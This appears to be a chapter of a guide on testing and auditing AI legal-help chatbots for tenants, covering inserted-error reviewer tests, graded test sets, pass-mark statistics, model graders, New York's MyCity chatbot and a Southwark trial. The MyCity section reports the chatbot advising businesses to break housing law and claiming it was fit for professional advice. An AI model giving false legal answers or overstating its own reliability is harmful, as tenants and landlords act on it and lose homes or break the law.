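An organisation can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by putting known errors into the review queue and counting how many they correct. An approval rate, such as Caddy's 80%, does not measure this.

1. **Write the test drafts.** A housing lawyer takes answers already known to be correct and changes one thing in each. The changes should resemble the tool's real mistakes, such as a wrong number of days, a rule from another state, a missing exception or a real citation that doesn't support the claim.
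2. **Add some correct drafts.** A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate and is no use to anyone. Counting how often reviewers reject or spoil good answers prevents this.
3. **Mix them into normal work.** Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. If test errors appear too often, people will check more carefully than usual and the result will be too high.
4. **Block the test drafts from leaving the system.** They should use invented tenants, and the software must stop an approved one from reaching a real adviser or tenant.
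5. **Record what the reviewer did.** Replacing one wrong deadline with another counts as a miss.

Suppose reviewers see 30 inserted errors and catch 24. Their measured catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61% to 92%. If the tool produces 50 wrong drafts in every 1,000 and reviewers read every draft, that range means they would miss about 4 to 20 of the wrong ones. Catching 96 of 120 would also give 80%, with a narrower interval of about 72% to 87%.

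Even the small test takes 40 hours of reviewing. If one draft in 20 contains an inserted error, reviewers have to read 600 drafts, at four minutes each, to see 30 inserted errors. They would do most of this work anyway, and a small organisation could spread it over several months.

The catch rate for each type of error matters more than the overall rate. The 24 catches might include all 15 invented citations but only 9 of 15 wrong deadlines. Reviewers would then have caught 60% of the errors most likely to make someone lose their home, and with only 15 examples the true rate could be from about 32% to 84%. The organisation should test reviewers with more wrong deadlines to get a better estimate, and have a second person check every date in the meantime.

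Managers should combine the test results for the whole team. A handful of test errors per person is too few to rank reviewers fairly, and reviewers who expect punishment will reject good drafts to protect themselves. If reviewers still miss many wrong deadlines after changes to the screen and the workload, the tool should stop drafting dates. The reviewer can then work out the dates from the tenant's papers and have a colleague check them.

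## Testing before launch and auditing afterwards

Inserted errors show how well the reviewers work, but to learn how often the tool is wrong, an organisation has to grade its answers to tenants' questions before launch and keep grading them once real tenants use it. Few legal-help services have published how they do this. The fullest account comes from the People's Law School in British Columbia, which released the questions, answers and grades from its tests of Beagle+.

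### Building and grading the test set

People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes testing a chatbot on 42 questions that real people had asked, chosen because they were hard. Eight were high-risk questions that the school's websites answered well. The websites had no answer to 17 others, which tested whether the chatbot would stay within its sources. Five needed up-to-date law, and the other 12 came from recent conversations. Staff wrote an ideal answer to each question, and three lawyers graded responses from seven versions of the chatbot.

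A housing service can follow a similar procedure:

1. **Collect real questions.** Staff draw them at random from call notes, emails and chats, remove anything that identifies the tenant, and keep the spelling mistakes.
2. **Add rare, dangerous ones.** If 2% of questions involve a lockout, 300 random questions will include only about six. Staff should add several dozen about lockouts, violence, self-harm and court papers, and report those results separately.
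3. **Write a model answer to each question.** It lists the points a good answer must contain, the source for each, and the date someone last checked the law.
4. **Have housing lawyers grade the answers.** They grade correctness, completeness and safety separately, without knowing which version of the tool wrote which answer.
5. **Ask each question several times, in varied wording.** One unsafe answer to any wording counts as a failure.
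6. **Set the pass mark before anyone sees the results.** Afterwards, a team with a launch date will find reasons to accept whatever score it got.
7. **Retest after any change of law, source or model.**

Separate grades matter because an answer can pass one and fail another. The table shows grades for four invented replies to a tenant in England who writes, "My landlord changed the locks while I was at work."

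| Reply | Correct | Complete | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the landlord needed a court order and the tenant can claim compensation | Yes | No, it leaves out how to get back in tonight | No, the tenant may start a slow claim and sleep outside |
| Says the same, and gives the council's number and an emergency housing line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the right steps but names the wrong Act | No | Yes | Yes |
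| Says only that it can't advise, and gives the emergency line | Yes | No | Yes |

The People's Law School graded responses separately for safety and value. A response was unsafe if it was legally wrong on a point that affects someone's rights or next steps, so a slightly wrong agency name didn't count. For value, the lawyers looked at tone and whether the response helped the person act. The last two versions they tested were about equally safe (40 and 41 of the 42 answers), but the number of "very valuable" answers rose from 10 to 25. The last version's one unsafe answer was graded "very unsafe", which an average score would have hidden.

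Other testers use more grades. *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* proposes 22 criteria for answers to people with civil legal problems. Legal aid lawyers and court self-help staff reviewed the criteria. Georgia Appleseed, a US legal non-profit, scored 12 answers on six criteria in *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*, including risk of harm and whether the chatbot referred the parent to a lawyer. Three grades are enough for most housing services, because lawyers have to apply them hundreds of times.

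Repeating test questions matters because a tool's answers vary. If a tool gets a question wrong one time in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Asking three times lowers that to 73%, and asking ten times to 35%. Asking every question ten times is too much, but it is reasonable for questions about court deadlines.

Some tests should also be whole conversations that leave out important facts, such as the notice date, because a test that supplies them can't show whether the tool would ask. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), Escher, Elliott and colleagues turned 65 US court cases about unlicensed legal practice into three-turn conversations and put them to 23 general chatbots, three times each. Software labelled almost 27,000 responses for whether they gave legal advice. Four attorneys then each read ten transcripts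 in their own field and found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts before advising, a problem the labels couldn't capture.

### Setting a pass mark

People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025) reports that the school waited until February 2024 to launch the Beagle+ chatbot, when it put accuracy at 99%. The wait was admirable, but the 99% can't be a single score on the 42 questions, because one wrong answer would lower that score to 98%. The school also put accuracy at 90% in December 2023, a month after a version had given safe answers to 41 of the 42 questions. "Accurate" and "safe" probably meant different things, and an organisation that sets a pass mark should write down which it means.

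To pass, the tool should give no unsafe answer to any of the dangerous questions, however many times staff ask them. For the random questions, the organisation decides the highest rate of unsafe answers it could accept, then tests enough questions to be confident that the tool's rate is lower. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, for example, it needs to test 59 random questions if none gets an unsafe answer, 93 if one does, or 124 if two do.

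The acceptable error rate depends on what tenants would otherwise get. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with a control group of lawyers on the same 200 US legal research questions. A legal aid organisation could have its paralegals answer 50 of the test questions under normal time limits, and mix their answers with the tool's before the lawyers grade them. If the paralegals make serious errors in 4% of answers, it makes little sense to demand a perfect score from the tool on routine questions.

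### What a clean test proves

A test with no errors doesn't show that the tool makes none. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n random questions without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random questions, all answered correctly | The true error rate could still be as high as |
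|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 42 | 7% |
| 91 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same answer. A two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions, is slightly more cautious and gives 21% for 16 questions. Alaska's court cut its probate chatbot's test from 91 questions to 16, which made even a perfect score much weaker evidence of the chatbot's accuracy.

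The error bars that spreadsheets and many AI papers use are misleading here. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width when every answer is right, which would imply that a tool with 16 correct answers out of 16 never makes mistakes. In their simulations, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and free software can calculate both.

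This arithmetic assumes that staff drew the test questions at random from the questions tenants will ask. If lawyers write the 91 questions themselves, the set may be harder or easier than real use, and nobody can tell which from the set alone. If the tool passes, the organisation knows that it can answer those 91 questions, which is useful, but can't conclude that it will get at most 3% of tenants' questions wrong.

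Tuning causes a similar problem, because once developers have changed a tool until it passes a question, passing that question shows only that the repair worked. The organisation therefore needs one set of questions that developers can use freely and a sealed set that they see only after the launch decision. A published set can also end up in a model's training data. Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a US conference session, reports that speakers advised keeping the main test set private for this reason.

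Rewording questions doesn't enlarge the sample either. If staff ask 30 questions in ten wordings each, they have 300 answers but only 30 independent problems, because a tool that has the wrong notice period will probably get all ten wordings wrong. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring this kind of grouping makes error bars too narrow. If the tool makes no errors in the test, the cautious upper limit on its error rate is about 10%, the figure for 30 questions.

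### Retesting and grading by another model

The whole test must be repeated whenever the model changes. According to People's Law School's page *Beagle+*, its chatbot now runs on ChatGPT-5.4. The latest published test results are for GPT-4-turbo in November 2023, and no test of the current version seems to be public. An organisation that buys a tool should require the supplier to notify it before changing the model. When a law changes, staff should rewrite the affected model answers in advance and run those questions on the day the new rule starts.

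The software can rerun a test in under an hour, but grading the answers takes far longer. A lawyer who spends five minutes on each answer needs 25 hours to grade 300 answers, or 225 hours if staff ask each question three times in each of three wordings. Many developers therefore have a second language model grade each answer against a reference answer.

The results vary widely. In *LexPilot*, the benchmark of Chinese civil consultations, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with legal experts on 92.7% of judgments, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (95.3%). *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o grade long written answers from a Polish legal exam. Even with the grading criteria and the correct analysis, GPT-4o scored every answer higher than the official committee did and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee found. GPT-4o is an old model, but the type of answer probably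 matters too, because comparing a short reply with a list of required points is easier than judging a long argument.

A model can agree with human graders on most answers and still misjudge a tool's accuracy. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people and a model graded the same answers to questions about statutes and agreed on 88.3% of them. The model wrongly failed 10.8% and wrongly passed 0.9%, so it put accuracy at 62%, while the people put it at 72%. This model was too strict, which is safer than being too lenient when a tenant's home is at stake, but an organisation can't assume that its own grader will err in that direction.

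*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the grader like a medical test with known error rates. If people have graded some of the same answers, the organisation can correct the model's figure:

true accuracy = (share the model passed − share of wrong answers it passes) ÷ (share of right answers it passes − share of wrong answers it passes)

Suppose a model grades a tool's answers and passes 92% of them. On answers that lawyers have also graded, the model passes 98% of those the lawyers marked right and 50% of those they marked wrong. The tool's corrected accuracy is (0.92 − 0.50) ÷ (0.98 − 0.50), or 87.5%. This means one answer in eight is wrong, compared with about one in twelve under the uncorrected figure.

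It is hard to measure how often the automatic grader passes wrong answers, because a good tool produces few of them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against relying on uncorrected scores even when agreement looks almost perfect, and sets a minimum of 15 human grades for a correction. Fifteen grades are enough for the software to run but too few here. If 5% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 15 will contain no wrong answers almost half the time. Staff can also test the grader on the altered drafts that a housing lawyer writes to test reviewers. Real errors may be subtler than invented ones, so lawyers should add each real error they find to this test set.

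*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against assuming that one calibration suits two different models, so the check has to be repeated when the tool's model changes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that human grading mistakes carry through into the correction, so at least two lawyers should grade the calibration answers independently and settle their differences. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies and rates an answer key prepared independently by experts as the strongest check on an automatic grader. Only 13 of the studies tested their graders for bias.

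The best use of an automatic grader is to decide what lawyers read first. They should read every answer it fails, every answer that contains a deadline, and a random sample of the rest. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team behind the UK government's chatbot similarly uses automatic grading to test each change and has experts read the conversation logs. People reviewed more than 1,000 answers by hand during the pilots, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*.

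### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer questions from business owners, including landlords, using more than 2,000 official web pages. Reporters at The Markup tested it in March 2024. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) describes how the chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, but told all ten colleagues who then asked the same question that landlords did not. A tester who saw only the first answer would have missed the error.

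Mayor Eric Adams left the chatbot online while staff worked on it, and officials argued that such tools improve with use. The city added a warning not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). A tenant lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs and got an unqualified no. Reporters who asked it the same question twice got two quite different replies.

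In December 2025, the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, published its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*. The office had told the auditors that the chatbot was consistently over 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors found that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of questions with recorded responses. When they divided by all questions asked, accuracy for August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office had also left answers with "room for improvement" out of its calculation.

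The auditors and the office also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback. The office reported about 2% because it divided by all responses, which counted everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors were right to reject that calculation, but their own figure doesn't measure the error rate either, because only about 3% of answers were rated and people who got a bad answer may have been more likely to rate it.

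One of the office's reports listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, but the chatbot had not answered 23 of them. The audit doesn't explain how the office chose the 48. If they were typical, the chatbot would have failed to answer almost half of all suitable questions. That doesn't fit even the auditors' lower accuracy figures, so the list probably included a disproportionate number of failures. The auditors accept that their own test results can't be generalized to all use of the chatbot.

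Those tests still exposed inconsistent responses that the office had missed, as its weekly report for August 2025 had recorded none. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed one when the auditors moved the word "kid" to the end. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the result. The auditors pointed out that this inconsistency could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

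The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it cost around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city had taken it down by February 4, almost two years after the first report that it was encouraging landlords to break the law. The mayor presented the closure as a way to save money.

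### Choosing the denominator

A service can raise its reported accuracy by changing which questions it counts. Suppose tenants ask a tool 1,000 questions within its subject, and it answers 900 of them, 855 correctly. The tool is 95% accurate if the service counts only the questions it answered, but it correctly answered only 85.5% of all the questions. Both figures are legitimate. A tenant can use the first to judge how far to trust a reply, and a manager can use the second to see how often the tool helped.

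A service should report the shares of all questions within its subject that got a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. In the example, these are 85.5%, 4.5% and 10%. Combining the last two, as the New York auditors' method may do, counts a refusal as equal to a wrong deadline. Leaving refusals out, as the city did, lets a tool raise its score by declining hard questions. The report should also state how many questions staff excluded as off-topic and who decided, because failures can most easily be left out of the count at this step. Abandoned chats should be reported separately.

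### Auditing real conversations

Testing can't anticipate everything tenants will ask, so the grading continues after launch. Lawyers at the People's Law School read every conversation for at least the first 18 months, and the school's *Beagle+ is generating attention* (2025) describes a pilot of automatic grading to reduce that work. According to Citizen Portal's summary, there had been more than 15,000 conversations by January 2026, and a review team equal to 0.4 of a full-time post was by then reading flagged conversations.

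A small service can realistically read every conversation. At three minutes each, 15,000 conversations over two years would take 375 hours a year, or about a fifth of one person's time. A larger service needs a random sample to measure the error rate and a targeted sample to find harm. The targeted sample should include every conversation that mentions court papers, a lockout or violence, and every one that the automatic grader failed. Staff must keep the two samples apart when they calculate rates, because including conversations chosen for their likely problems would inflate the error rate.

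The larger the random sample, the rarer the errors auditors can find. If the same mistake appears in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including it, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Auditors should read the whole conversation, including the tenant's messages, and grade it on the same three scales as the test set. Once a quarter, they can also ask the tool the questions it refused.

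Tenants mostly complain about errors they can see, such as a broken link or a reply in the wrong language, but a tenant who received a wrong deadline doesn't know it. In 2024, 79% of Beagle+ users who gave a rating found it helpful, but that is weak evidence that the legal information was correct. Duty lawyers, court clerks and advisers who meet the tenant later are the ones who notice legal errors, so the organisation should give them an address for reports and answer within a day. Outside testers also help. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a UK body that works on tax for people on low incomes, tested GOV.UK Chat after its launch and concluded that its accuracy might still be limited, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

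Each confirmed error needs a repair and a new test question. The People's Law School flagged about 1% of conversations in the first year. Its staff fixed roughly half of these by changing the content and the other half by changing the system prompt, for instance by telling Beagle+ to ask which level of court was involved. They then asked it the original questions again. A prompt change affects every answer, so the organisation should also rerun the developers' full set of test questions.

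### Correcting tenants who already have the wrong answer

Fixing the tool does not help tenants who have already read the wrong answer. The Markup noted that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on MyCity's false answers. No legal-help service appears to have published an account of tracing the people it misinformed, so the steps below are a proposal.

Suppose an editor enters the deadline for answering an eviction lawsuit as ten days instead of five, and a court clerk reports the error two weeks later. Staff first switch off answers about court papers. They then search the transcripts for "ten days" and other wordings the model may have used, such as "a week and a half". They find 60 conversations, 35 of which include a phone number. A paralegal sorts these 35 by the date each tenant received the papers and first calls those who still have time to respond. The paralegal tells each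 tenant that the tool gave the wrong deadline, gives them the correct date, and explains how to respond.

A tenant whose deadline has passed should speak to a lawyer the same day. The organisation should offer the tenant a letter stating the tool's answer and when the tenant received it, because a court that can excuse a late response may want to know why it was late. Managers who worry that the letter admits fault should consult the insurer and a lawyer quickly, but hiding the cause from the tenant would make the harm worse.

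The other 25 tenants were anonymous. Staff can put a correction at the top of the chat page and send it to the court's self-help desk and local advice agencies, though many of the 25 won't see it. To make more tenants reachable, the tool can offer to take a phone number "in case we need to correct this answer" whenever someone asks about a deadline. The organisation must also keep transcripts long enough to search them, and a few months would cover most eviction deadlines.

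### When to suspend the tool

MyCity stayed online partly because nobody seems to have decided in advance when it should be taken offline. Dussert proposes a cycle in which a model passes a test, a person approves it for use, and it returns to quarantine if monitoring shows that its results have deteriorated. A housing service can adopt this cycle with a short written list.

| What staff find | What they do |
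|---|---|
| A wrong court deadline, or advice to leave a home the tenant may stay in | Switch off that topic within the hour |
| A missed message about danger or self-harm | Close the chat until the trigger works in repeated tests |
| The same serious error after a repair | Close the tool until it passes the full test |
| Four serious errors in a random 100 conversations, where one is normal | Close the tool and investigate |
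| A new model that nobody has tested | Return to the old model or close the tool |

The limit of four serious errors is high enough that chance alone will rarely reach it. If the true rate is still 1%, a sample of 100 will contain four or more only about one time in 50. Whoever is on duty should be able to close the tool without asking a manager, but reopening it should require a housing lawyer's approval.

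Suspending the whole tool takes it away from tenants who relied on it at night, so closing one topic is usually better. The page should show a phone number and approved instructions in place of whatever is closed. A tool may need real users to improve, but volunteers and advisers can provide much of that experience without exposing tenants to its errors.

### Whether tenants end up better off

A tool can pass every audit without affecting whether tenants keep their homes. Measuring that effect requires comparing tenants who were offered the tool with similar tenants who were not. Users' impressions aren't enough to show it. *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (Arundel, 2025) cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% more productive, but they had taken 19% longer.

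The Centre for Homelessness Impact's trial makes this comparison in Southwark, a London borough. The council identifies residents who might benefit, and half of them, chosen at random, are offered Housing Helper, a chatbot from the social enterprise Change Please that works in over 100 languages. The others receive the usual services. Arundel and Whelan, in *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention*, put the trial's size at about 9,000 households.

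There are no results yet. In February 2026, recruitment was about to start and the researchers expected final results in spring 2027, according to the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice*.

The result will depend heavily on how many people use the chatbot, because the trial compares everyone offered it with everyone who was not. The trial measures whether the council owes a household a homelessness duty. Suppose it would normally owe one to 10% of these households. With 4,500 households in each group, the trial could reliably detect a fall to about 8.2%. If only one household in five used the chatbot, it would have to prevent almost nine in ten cases among its users to produce a fall that large. A finding of no difference could therefore mean either that the advice didn't help or that too few people used the chatbot, so the researchers will need to publish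 usage figures alongside the result.
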